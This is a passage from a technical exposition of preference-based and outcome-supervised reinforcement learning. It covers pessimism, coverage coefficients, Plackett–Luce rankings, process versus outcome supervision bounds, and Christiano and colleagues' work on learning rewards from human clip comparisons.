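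A poor reference can undo the benefit of pessimism. If C is the reference in the three-action example, the agent assumes the worst about how A compares with C. A then scores −1.96 − 5 = −6.96 and C scores 0, so the agent picks C again. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, which here is A's.

### Why it is enough to cover one good policy

The theorem for pessimistic maximum likelihood bounds the loss of the chosen policy π̂ against the best policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

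V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ c·κ·√((d + ln(1/δ))/N)·Λ, with Λ = √(wᵀ(M/N)⁻¹w) and w = φ(π*) − v.

The coverage term Λ is small if the comparisons contain a lot of information in the direction from the reference to the best policy. If M has no inverse, we add a small multiple of the identity to M/N, which adds a small term to the bound.

No other policy appears in Λ. To see why, write V̲(π) for the pessimistic score and measure true values from the same reference. The loss splits into three parts:

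V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̲(π*)] + [V̲(π*) − V̲(π̂)] + [V̲(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The second part is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score. The third is at most zero because the true θ lies in the confidence set, so no policy's score exceeds its true value. The loss is therefore at most the first part, which is how far the best policy's pessimistic score falls below its true value. Uncertainty about a bad policy only lowers that policy's score. Without pessimism, the third part would be the amount by which the fitted reward overestimates the chosen policy's value, which caused the loss in the example.

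With A as the reference, Λ is about 1 if B is the best action and about 32 if C is. If C is best, Λ grows as √N with further comparisons of A and B, which cancels the 1/√N in the bound, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. No useful guarantee could hold in this case, because if C were better than A by 1, the pessimistic agent would still pick A and lose 1. The same proof works with any other policy in place of π*, so the agent also does nearly as well as the best policy among those the data cover.

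An action can be covered without ever being compared, because coverage depends on directions in feature space. In the four-action example, the judge never sees the best action. But the best action's features differ from the third's by (0, 1), the same difference as between the first two actions, which the judge compares N − 1 times. In the simulations, the pessimistic agent's loss therefore shrank towards zero on the same data that gave a misleading plain estimate.

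Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of Λ√(d/N) on all problems with coverage term Λ. Pessimism's dependence on Λ, d and N is therefore optimal, though the lower bound doesn't cover the dependence on κ.

### Rankings of more than two items

A judge who sees K responses to a prompt can rank them all. The *Plackett–Luce model*, the usual model for such rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge first picks one of the K responses as the best, with probability proportional to exp(its reward), then picks the best of the remaining K − 1 in the same way, and so on. If three responses have exp(reward) of 3, 2 and 1, the judge ranks them in that order with probability 3/6 · 2/3 = 1/3. For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model.

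The agent can maximise this likelihood directly, or it can split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them. OpenAI used the second method for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human rankings. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, since a judge who puts X above Y and Y above Z has also put X above Z. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates still converge and that both lead to a good policy when combined with pessimism. With enough data, the full likelihood has the smaller variance. Their finite-sample bound is worse for the full likelihood, by an extra factor of K², but they attribute this to a loose proof. In simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9.

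The loss from splitting is modest. When all items are equally good, the large-sample formulas give the split estimate a variance 6 per cent higher at K = 4 and 14 per cent higher at K = 9. Treating the pairs as independent when building the confidence set is a greater danger. A ranking of nine items contains 36 pairs but only as much information as about twelve separate comparisons. An agent that does so would underestimate the variance by a factor of 3.3 and make its confidence set about half as wide as it should be, which removes much of the protection that pessimism provides.

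### Whole trajectories and general reward functions

For episodes with many steps, the same theorem holds if the agent knows the transitions, with the difference in total features, φ(τ) − φ(τ′), replacing the features of single actions. The constant κ then grows exponentially with the horizon, as it does for agents that explore.

The theorem also applies only to linear rewards. For nonlinear rewards such as neural networks, Zhu and colleagues proved only a bound with an error term that remains even with unlimited data. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this limitation by measuring errors in reward differences instead of in θ. Their reward r can be any function of the whole trajectory, as long as the true reward r* belongs to the class of candidates the agent considers.

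Their confidence set comes directly from the likelihood. It contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum:

ln P(labels | r) ≥ max over r′ of ln P(labels | r′) − ζ.

In the three-action example, ζ = 3 gives almost the same worst cases as the ellipsoid, −0.56 for B and −3.1 for C before the length limit. This set can be defined with only a likelihood, without the features and matrix that the ellipsoid requires.

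The width ζ depends on the size of the class. Suppose the class is finite, with m candidates, and r is one of them. For each comparison, the ratio P(label | r)/P(label | r*) averages 1 when the labels follow the true reward r*, because the probabilities under r sum to 1. The product of these ratios over N independent comparisons also averages 1, so it exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ/m. Summed over all m candidates, these probabilities total at most δ. This bounds the chance that any candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by more than ln(m/δ). If ζ is at least ln(m/δ), the set therefore contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this margin is 16.8, however many comparisons there are. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace m with the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class. For a linear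 reward with d features, the logarithm of that number is of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

A wrong candidate can stay in the set only if it predicts the labels about as well as the true reward does. Zhan and colleagues turn this into a general error bound. With high probability, every r in the set satisfies

average of [(r(τ) − r(τ′)) − (r*(τ) − r*(τ′))]² ≤ c·κ²·ln(m/δ)/N,

where the average runs over new pairs drawn in the same way as the data. The factor κ² converts errors in preference probabilities, which the labels limit, into errors in reward. The maximum-likelihood reward is itself in the set, so the bound applies to it too. It requires the true maximum of the likelihood, though, and training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding that.

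The agent's policy maximises the lowest lead over a reference distribution of trajectories that any reward in the set allows. Its loss against a target policy is at most

C_r·κ·√(c·ln(m/δ)/N).

The coverage coefficient C_r is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, of the error in the target's lead over the reference to the typical error on the compared pairs. It is large if some reward agrees with the true reward on the data but not on the target. For linear rewards, the result matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithms. C_r is zero if the target is the reference itself, so an agent that uses the policy that generated its data as the reference will, with high probability, do at least as well as that policy.

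If the transitions are unknown, the agent also fits them by maximum likelihood, builds a confidence set for each step, and plans for the worst combination of rewards and transitions. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the number of trajectories needed for this as order C_P²R²H²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the class of transition models. Here R is the largest total reward, ε is the acceptable loss, and C_P is a coverage coefficient for transitions. These trajectories need no labels, so they may be much cheaper than comparisons.

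### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

Offline learning with a reward after every step usually requires only *per-step coverage*, which means that the data contain each state and action the target policy visits, at a rate not much below the target's own. *Trajectory coverage* requires the same for complete trajectories. If the actions in the data were chosen by tossing a coin between A and B at each of H steps, and the target always plays A, then A is twice as frequent under the target as in the data. But the all-A trajectory is 2^H times as frequent, which is 1,024 times for H = 10 and about 10³⁰ times for H = 100.

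Zhan and colleagues show that C_r² never exceeds the trajectory ratio if the reference is one of the two distributions that produced the data. The gap between them depends on the class of rewards. In the coin-toss example with H = 10, C_r² is only 5 if the reward is a sum over steps, because the tosses are independent and errors in the rewards of different steps can't cancel in every comparison. C_r² can be of the order of 1,000 if the reward can be any function of the trajectory. For example, the reward might include a bonus only for the trajectory that plays A ten times, which would appear in only about one pair in 500. Zhan and colleagues prove that some dependence on the trajectory ratio is unavoidable for such rewards.

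They also prove that per-step coverage can be insufficient for rewards that are sums over steps. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the data contain only AB and BA, in equal numbers. Each action appears at each step half the time, so per-step coverage is good. One possible reward gives 1 for every A and another gives 1 for every B. Both give AB and BA a total of 1, so under either reward the judge is equally likely to prefer either trajectory, and the labels contain no information about which reward is true. The best policy gets a total of 2 by playing AA under the first reward and BB under the second. Whatever the agent does, the amounts by which it falls short of 2 under the two rewards add up to 2, so it falls short by at least 1 under one of them.

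*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* takes this result to mean that trajectory coverage is essential when learning from preferences. But the counterexample relies on an unusual data set in which the second action is always the opposite of the first. A policy that depends only on the current state and the step number can't produce that pattern here. Such a policy would sometimes play AA and BB too, and comparing those two would show which is better. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that per-step coverage is enough for their algorithm OPAC if a single policy of this kind generated all the trajectories and the reward is a sum over steps. Their bound includes preference-model constants, which they treat as fixed.

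Data from several sources may not meet this condition. If half the trajectories come from a policy that always plays AB and half from one that always plays BA, the mixture is the data set in the counterexample. An archive that pools attempts by different people or programs could have the same gap, and per-step counts would not reveal it.

Comparisons of single actions avoid the problem of dividing a total among steps. Zhan and colleagues fit the advantages of actions to these comparisons and choose the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state, without pessimism. The data must include every action in the states that the best policy visits, because an estimate without pessimism could overrate an action that the judge never saw. If the best action always beats the others by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

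### Approximations to the worst case

Pessimism is easy to compute for three actions. For a long episode, the agent has to search over policies, and for each policy over all rewards in the confidence set. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general. For a practical version, they replace the set with a penalty. The policy and the reward function, usually two neural networks, take turns to improve opposite objectives:

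max over π, min over r of V_r(π) − V_r(reference) − β·ln P(labels | r).

The reward network lowers the policy's reward relative to the reference's, while the last term keeps the network consistent with the labels. Lowering β makes the policy more cautious but lets the reward move further from the maximum-likelihood fit.

With a fixed β, the penalty is not equivalent to the confidence set. In the three-action example with A as the reference, the solution for β below 2 is a policy that plays C with probability β/2 and otherwise plays A. The reward network lowers θ_C until C is worth the same as A, so avoiding C altogether gains the policy nothing. With β = 0.2 the agent plays C a tenth of the time, and when β is 2 or more it always plays C. The right β therefore depends on the problem, and an agent that can't run new episodes has no direct way to test its choice.

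More recent methods try to keep the guarantee without the hard search. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* treats the task as a game between a policy and a model, and bounds the data required without building a confidence set. *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes a tractable conservative method that improves on an arbitrary reference policy. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that a KL penalty towards a policy that imitates expert demonstrations can replace pessimism when that policy also generated the compared trajectories.

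Other substitutes lack such a proof. Zhu and colleagues suggest existing offline methods such as conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. The planner can also use an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained on resampled copies of the data or from different random starting points. It then scores each policy by the lowest prediction in the group, or by the average minus a multiple of the spread.

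An ensemble can miss the uncertainty that matters most here. If the agent resamples the 1,001 comparisons in the three-action example with replacement, 37 per cent of the copies leave out the one comparison that involves C. With a slight penalty on θ, the models fitted to those copies give C a reward of 0, and the rest give it about 1.96. C never lost a comparison, so no model puts it below A, and under the lowest prediction the two tie. The average minus one standard deviation is 0.29, which still puts C first. But subtracting two standard deviations gives −0.65, so the agent chooses A.

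## One outcome label against a reward at every step

A judge who watches a robot take 100 steps to fold a shirt could score every step or give one verdict at the end. Researchers who train language models call the first *process supervision* and the second *outcome supervision*. Process supervision takes a lot of work, since someone has to check every line of a long solution, so it is worthwhile only if an agent needs many more trajectories when each has one outcome label instead of a reward for each of its H steps. How many more it needs depends mainly on how the step rewards combine into the outcome. If they add up and the data cover each step well, the increase is a factor of a modest power of H. If the outcome is good only when every step is good, the agent may need exponentially more trajectories.

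### Turning totals into step rewards

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) starts from a fixed set of N trajectories and the total reward of each. The agent fits a per-step reward r̂ to half of the trajectories by least squares, so that the sum of r̂ along each trajectory is close to the reported total. It then labels every step of the other half with r̂ and passes the result to any offline algorithm that needs step rewards.

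The danger is that errors can cancel. If r̂ is too high for one step and too low for another, the totals still fit, but a new policy might take only the overrated steps. Let e(τ) be the error of r̂ in the total for trajectory τ. Least squares makes e(τ)² small on average under the policy μ that generated the data, whereas the agent needs e(τ) to be small under the policy π that it is considering. Let C be the per-step coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often π and μ take a given action in a given state and step. Jia and colleagues prove that the average of e(τ)² under π is at most about H³C times its average under μ. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) improves this lemma, and Ren and Xie use the improved version in the form

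(E_π[e(τ)])² ≤ H · C · E_μ[e(τ)²].

The bound holds because errors at different steps can't keep cancelling if μ chooses each action from the current state and step alone. Let V(s) be the average sum of errors still to come from state s under μ, and let A(s, a) be the amount by which taking action a changes that average. Along any trajectory,

e(τ) = V(s₁) + Σ A(s_h, a_h) + (terms for chance transitions).

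Under μ, every A term and every chance term has mean zero given everything that happened before it. The terms are therefore uncorrelated and their mean squares add, so E_μ[e(τ)²] is at least V(s₁)² + Σ E_μ[A(s_h, a_h)²]. If the error in the totals is small, every A must be small on the data. Under π, the average total error is V(s₁) + Σ E_π[A(s_h, a_h)]. Since π takes each action in each state at most C times as often as μ does, the mean square of each A term under π is at most C times its value under μ. Summing the H terms introduces a factor of H.

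Suppose μ chooses between A and B by a coin toss at each of H steps, and r̂ is too high by 1 for every A and too low by 1 for every B. The squared error of the total then averages H on the data. For a policy that always plays A, the squared error is H², which is H times as large. The lemma bounds this ratio by 2H, since C = 2. Taking square roots, for H = 100 the error in a policy's value is at most about 14 times the typical error on the data. A bound based on trajectory coverage would give a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The argument fails for the earlier data set of only AB and BA, where the two errors always cancel.

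With totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and m candidate reward functions, Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's value by a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C·ln(m/δ)/N).

The improved lemma would reduce H^(3/2) to √H, so for H = 100 the factor would be 10 instead of 1,000. Because the agent fixes r̂ before it plans, C has to cover every policy the agent might choose. With pessimism, C only has to cover the best policy.

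The same conversion works for preference labels, with maximum likelihood in place of least squares. The bound contains an extra factor of V·exp(2V), where V is the largest possible total. For V = 5 this factor is about 110,000, so the coverage result does not reduce the problem of saturation.

Per-step coverage is also less useful for language models than it sounds. Jia and colleagues point out that if each token is an action and the state is the text so far, the last state contains nearly the whole trajectory, so per-step coverage amounts to trajectory coverage. In the coin-toss example, recording all earlier actions in the state would raise C from 2 to 2^H.

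An agent that can restart an episode from the middle can also get step labels from outcomes by taking an action, letting some policy μ finish the episode several times, and averaging the results. The average estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from that point on. Several methods for language models use such estimates as step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage, Q(s, a) minus the expected total reward from s under μ, is a valid step reward for any μ, because the expected sum of a policy's advantages equals its value minus μ's value. Q itself is not valid, because it counts later rewards more than once.

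Suppose action X yields a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, while Y yields nothing immediately and 0.9 at the next step, where the agent has no choice. X is better, but summing Q over the two steps gives 1 for X and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for Y. If μ chooses X and Y with equal probability, their advantages are +0.05 and −0.05 at the first step and 0 at the next, so summing advantages ranks X higher.

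### Exploring with outcome labels

An agent that collects its own data can't assume that the data cover the best policy. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces coverage with *coverability*, a property of the environment. The coverability C_cov is the smallest number C for which some distribution at each step covers every policy with a ratio of at most C. The agent doesn't need to know these distributions. In a small environment C_cov is at most |S||A|, because the uniform distribution achieves that ratio, and in the coin-toss example it is 2 for any horizon.

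In every round, the agent chooses a value function and a reward function together. It maximises the predicted value at the start of the episode, minus one penalty if the value function is inconsistent with the reward function and another if the reward function misses the observed totals. It then runs H episodes. In the h-th of these it follows the resulting policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. With totals scaled to at most 1, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy is of order

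C_cov · d · H³/ε²,

where d measures the size of the function classes. This is about H times the bound for a comparable algorithm with step rewards. A version for preference labels has a bound of the same order, with a constant that depends on how sharply the judge distinguishes totals.

Choosing the two functions together matters. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that first fits a reward and then plans optimistically with it can get stuck running episodes that provide no useful information, and may never find a good policy. Jia and colleagues' two-stage conversion avoids this only because it assumes good data from the start.

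If transitions are deterministic, the agent does not need a separate reward function. The reward for a step is then the best total obtainable from that step on minus the best total obtainable after it, so a value function implies a total for every trajectory. The agent fits these implied totals to the observed ones. This is easier to compute and takes one episode per round, but the bound grows as H⁴ instead of H³.

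If C_cov is very large, learning from outcome labels can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even with two steps and known transitions. Chen and colleagues construct a family of such problems with d-dimensional rewards. An agent needs about d²/ε² episodes with step rewards, but any algorithm that uses only outcome labels needs a number exponential in d to come within 0.1 of the best policy. The problem is as hard as finding the best action when the reward is max(0, x) for a linear score x, which gives no signal wherever x is negative.

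A small example shows how much information summing the rewards can hide. Let an action be a direction a in d dimensions, let θ be an unknown direction, and let x = θ·a − ½. Ignoring constants that keep rewards positive, the first step gives a reward of x and the second gives max(0, −x). An agent that sees the first reward can find θ by linear regression. The total is x + max(0, −x) = max(0, x), which is zero unless a lies within 60 degrees of θ. For d = 100, fewer than four in a million random directions are that close. Fitting the right model to the totals doesn't help, because nearly all of them are zero. The coverability bound still holds but is useless here, because a distribution that covers every direction has to spread over exponentially many regions.

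### OPAC and the price of a total

Ren and Xie ask how many trajectories an offline agent needs if rewards add up. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, and the label is a number between 0 and H whose average is the true total. Their algorithm OPAC, short for outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic, keeps a policy (the actor) and a function f that predicts future reward from a state and an action (the critic). It starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and repeats two steps:

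1. It chooses f and a per-step reward r together so as to minimise a sum of three terms. The first is the lead that f gives the current policy over the actions in the data. The second is β times the inconsistency between f and r, and the third is β times the squared error of r on the labelled totals.
2. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f(s, a)/η) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

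The first term in step 1 makes the critic pessimistic, because f and r can lower the current policy's lead as long as they still fit the data. Step 2 is deliberately slow. With H = 10, two actions and 10,000 rounds, the formula for η gives about 425, so if the critic rates one action 1 higher than the other, its odds over the other action rise by only 0.24 per cent per round. At the end, the agent picks one round's policy at random and follows it for the whole episode.

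The fitted reward changes from round to round because each policy has its own worst case. The theorem assumes that the agent finds the exact minimum in step 1 and requires at least as many rounds as trajectories.

If the function classes contain what the algorithm needs to represent, the loss with n trajectories is of order H²√(C/n), so H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough for a loss of ε. Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound of order H⁴/ε² for C ≤ 2. With step rewards, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². Making the horizon ten times longer multiplies the bounds for outcome labels by 10,000 and the bound for step rewards by 1,000. If the acceptable loss is a fixed share of the maximum total reward, H, the bounds grow as H² for outcome labels and H for step rewards.

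The upper and lower bounds on outcome labels may differ by about a factor of H for the environments in the lower bound, even though they appear to match. The upper bound hides logarithms of the sizes of the function classes, and these environments have 2^H different reward functions, which gives a logarithm of about 0.7H.

These environments also show where the loss comes from. Each step has one state, so there are no transitions to learn, and two actions, with expected rewards (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2. The data policy chooses each action with equal probability, so coverage is good. The label is either 0 or H, and its mean is the trajectory's total expected reward. Changing one action changes the mean label by Δ, while the label's standard deviation is about H/2. With n trajectories, the agent can't tell which action is better if Δ is below about H/√n. When Δ is near this threshold, the agent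 chooses the worse action in a fixed share of the H steps and loses about HΔ, or H²/√n.

Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H over step rewards to the compression of H rewards into one number. In their own example, though, much of the cost comes from the noise in that number. The same calculation with other labels gives:

| Label on the same chain | Trajectories needed, up to constants |
|---|---|
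| A noisy reward (0 or 1) at every step | H²/ε² |
| The sum of those H noisy rewards | H³/ε² |
| A single 0 or H with the right average | H⁴/ε² |

If the label were the exact total reward, slightly more than H trajectories would be enough, because each gives one linear equation for the unknown rewards. A precise score at the end of an episode therefore gives far more information about the rewards than an all-or-nothing label with the same average.

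The preference version of OPAC changes the objective only by replacing the squared error on totals with a logistic loss on pairs. The critic still learns from the 2n individual trajectories. Adding the same constant to every total doesn't change the comparisons, so the reward error is measured in the proof by how much it varies between trajectories rather than by its size.

Ren and Xie emphasise that the H² factor remains in the bound on the loss. But for a judge of fixed sensitivity, it is multiplied by a factor of order √κ, which again grows exponentially with the horizon.

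### When every step has to succeed

In many tasks the outcome is not the sum of the step rewards. For example, one false line invalidates a proof, however good the other lines are. Ren and Xie model this by making each step reward 0 or 1 and the outcome their product, so the label is 1 only if every step succeeded. Outcome labels can then be almost useless even when per-step coverage is good.

Their construction resembles a combination lock. There are H steps with two actions each, one correct and one wrong, and the data policy tosses a coin at every step. Per-step coverage is 2, as in the additive case. But a trajectory gets the label 1 only if all H coin tosses match the secret combination, which happens with probability 2^(−H). Any other trajectory gets the label 0, whether it contains one mistake or thirty. Ren and Xie prove that, for some combination, the expected loss is at least

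¼(1 − n·2^(1−H)),

where the best policy has value 1. The loss is therefore at least 1/8 as long as n ≤ 2^(H−2). For H = 30, this means that 2²⁸, or about 2.7 × 10⁸, trajectories are not enough for a smaller loss. With that many, the chance that the data contain even one success is only 22 per cent.

With step labels, a single trajectory would reveal the whole combination, because a wrong action at any step shows that the other action is correct. If the label were the number of correct steps, a few dozen trajectories would be enough. With all-or-nothing labels, an agent that runs its own episodes would hardly do better than the offline agent, because each failure rules out only one of about a billion combinations.

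The difficulty depends on how often the data contain a success. If the data policy chose the correct action 90 per cent of the time instead of 50, it would open the lock in 4.2 per cent of episodes. About 24 trajectories would then contain one success on average, and one success reveals the combination. The horizon would still be 30, and per-step coverage would improve only from 2 to 1.1. But coverage of the successful trajectory, which is what matters for this outcome, would improve from about a billion to 24.

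Ren and Xie also give conditions under which learning from a nonlinear outcome takes only polynomially many trajectories. The agent must know the rule that combines step rewards into the outcome, and it must be possible to compute the outcome backwards from the last step. At each step, the result so far is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 and something is added, where both numbers depend smoothly on that step's reward. Sums and products both have this form. Two coefficients must also be small:

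- The *reward process coefficient* compares the difference between two candidate rewards, step by step, with the difference between the outcomes they predict on the data. It is large if very different step rewards lead to nearly the same outcomes. For the lock with H = 30 it is at least 30·2²⁹, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰.
- The *Bellman inverse coefficient* measures how much a difference in step rewards shrinks when the agent computes values backwards. For sums it is 1. For products, a difference at one step is multiplied by the chance of completing all later steps, so the coefficient is at most 1/v² if that chance is always at least v.

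In games that end at the first failure, different step rewards can produce the same outcome even without randomness. Suppose an episode stops counting after the first reward that isn't positive. Step rewards of 1, 1 and −1 then give the same outcome as ten steps of 0.1 each, although the first episode ended in failure and the second went steadily well. The abrupt stop violates the smoothness condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover this rule.

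An outcome equal to the maximum of the step rewards violates the condition on backward computation. Ren and Xie describe a case in which the last step always gives the maximum reward of 1, so the outcome contains no information about earlier steps and the reward process coefficient is infinite. But every policy that stays within the data is then equally good, so the agent doesn't need to know the earlier rewards. A large coefficient therefore doesn't prove that learning is hard, although a small one helps to guarantee that learning succeeds.

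### The dispute over step labels

The practical dispute began with experiments on mathematics problems. Ren and Xie cite a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues that compared step labels with outcome labels on word problems, and a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues in which step labels led to better results than outcome labels on harder problems. Jia and colleagues conclude from their theorem that such gaps probably reflect weaknesses in the algorithms rather than missing information. That inference is sound when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and per-step coverage is good. These conditions may not hold in mathematics, because a solution may need every step to be right and a language model's state is its whole text so far.

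Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that long reasoning falls outside the result of Jia and colleagues for the second reason, since coverage gets exponentially worse with the horizon. In Emadi's model, each later stage of a process blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier stage, so that only a share η of the signal survives. The information about a step therefore shrinks exponentially with its distance from the end. With n trajectories and an initial signal strength of Δ², the outcome is informative only about steps within roughly

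ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

of the end. For 10,000 trajectories and Δ² = 0.2, this critical horizon is 47 steps if η = 0.85 and 72 if η = 0.9. At η = 0.85, ten times as many trajectories would add only 14 steps. Running several continuations from the same point doesn't help much if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones.

Emadi uses this to explain why, in practice, value networks trained on outcome rewards predict nearly the same value for all early steps. If the outcomes contain almost no information about those steps, a constant prediction is close to the best available. The remedy in this model is to add intermediate checks, equally spaced if every stage blurs the signal to the same degree. However, the argument depends on η, and there is little blurring in a task where an early mistake reliably ruins the result.

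Adding up step labels can also reward the wrong thing. In Emadi's example, a 100-step process with 99 per cent accuracy at each step gets 99 steps right on average, but gets all 100 right in only 37 per cent of episodes. An agent that maximises the number of correct steps may settle on solutions that are only nearly right. Step labels show where the mistakes are, but the agent still has to combine the labels by the rule the task requires.

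None of these theorems includes the price of a label. Process supervision takes order H³/ε² trajectories with H labels on each, so it needs order H⁴/ε² labels, the same order as outcome supervision under the bounds of Ren and Xie. In the additive case, step labels therefore save nothing if trajectories are cheap to generate and every label costs the same. They save up to a factor of H if trajectories are the main expense, as they may be for a robot. On the combination lock, 30 step labels replace hundreds of millions of outcome labels, so step labels would be worth buying even if they were very expensive.

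The theorems also assume that step labels and outcome labels come from the same underlying reward, but in practice the two can disagree. If a student reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel, someone judging the outcome would call the solution good, while someone judging the steps would not. More outcome labels can't correct this, because the outcome label accurately records that the answer is right and doesn't measure whether the steps are correct.

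## Games and simulated robots trained from human comparisons of clips

Labelling short clips is a compromise between judging whole episodes and scoring every step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare clips of one to two seconds and fitted a neural network to their answers. The network assigns a reward to every step, and an agent learns to maximise these rewards. For Atari games, the network takes the last four screen images as input, whereas Akrour and colleagues had needed hand-made features to describe a trajectory.

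### Three processes at once

Three processes run in parallel. The agent plays and updates its policy to increase the current learned reward. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent episodes and sends them to a person to compare. A third process keeps refitting the reward network to these comparisons and passes the updated network to the agent.

The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model with clips in place of trajectories, so a clip's score is the sum of the network's rewards over its steps. The person can also call a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip. If the person can't compare the clips, the pair is left out of the data.

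Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random one time in ten. With r̂ for the learned reward, the probability of preferring clip τ to clip τ′ becomes

P(τ is preferred to τ′) = 0.9·σ(Σ r̂ − Σ r̂′) + 0.05.

Without this allowance, a single mistaken choice can distort the fit. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the loss is 10 and the gradient pulling the two totals together is close to its maximum size. The allowance reduces the loss to 3.0 and makes the gradient more than a thousand times smaller.

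The learned reward is the average of three networks, each trained on a resampled copy of the comparisons. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions vary most. If the networks give the first clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning, a label will help to decide between them. If all three give it 0.5, the person's choice is just as hard to predict, but a label won't help to decide between the networks because they already agree. The selection rule is crude, and on some tasks the agent did better with randomly chosen pairs. The agent maximises the average reward, with no bonus or penalty where the networks disagree.

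Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to a mean of zero and scaled it to a fixed standard deviation. They also removed early endings, which could make the best policy depend on that constant. In the usual versions of the robot tasks, for example, an episode ends when the robot falls over. They replaced that ending with a penalty, which the agent had to discover from the labels. This also prevented the end of an episode from revealing the task.

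Because the reward changes while the agent is learning, the experiments used policy-gradient methods, which cope relatively well with such changes. The robots were trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy, plus a bonus for varied actions. The game-playing agents were trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which compares the results of actions with a learned estimate of future reward. Labelling slowed as training went on.

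### Results against the true reward

The benchmark tasks have a true reward, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only for evaluation. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 labels from a synthetic judge, which always picks the clip with more true reward, did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. They suggest this is because the learned reward gives credit early, for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

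The seven Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 labels per game, each comparing two 25-step clips. The clips totalled 275,000 steps, or about 0.6 per cent of the 50 million on which the agent trained. With synthetic labels, the agent matched or nearly matched one trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came close in Seaquest and Qbert. It improved a lot in Breakout and SpaceInvaders but never reached the same level.

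Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked better than the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes a car, so it can learn little from the score, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Small differences between the results with human and synthetic labels mean little, because each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks.

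Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers labelled these clips themselves.

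### Labels from the start of training only

The method performed much worse when Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips came from weak players, so the reward network learned only part of what makes play good, which is the same coverage problem that occurs in offline learning.

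On the robot tasks, comparing clips was much more useful than comparing single steps. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what they were looking at, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clip length at which this no longer took up most of the comparison time.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of labels or environment steps. Nabail and colleagues describe one method that pretrains the reward network on similar tasks, and another, RUNE, that adds the ensemble's disagreement to the reward so that the agent seeks out unfamiliar behaviour. Their own method, UBP2, also changes how the program chooses clips to compare. It ranks pairs from all stored episodes and favours those with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty, so that fewer labels go to clips of poor play. The agent plans with its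 uncertainty bonuses only while it can still ask for labels, after which a learned policy takes over.

### Reward collected or distance from the best play

All these methods assume that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible. This regret covers a few steps of one episode, unlike the regret that an agent accumulates over N episodes of learning.

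Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward obtainable from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected total from taking action a in s and playing perfectly afterwards. The two models are

- summed reward: P(τ is preferred to τ′) = σ(Σ r(s, a) − Σ r(s′, a′)),
- regret: P(τ is preferred to τ′) = σ(R(τ′) − R(τ)), with R(τ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

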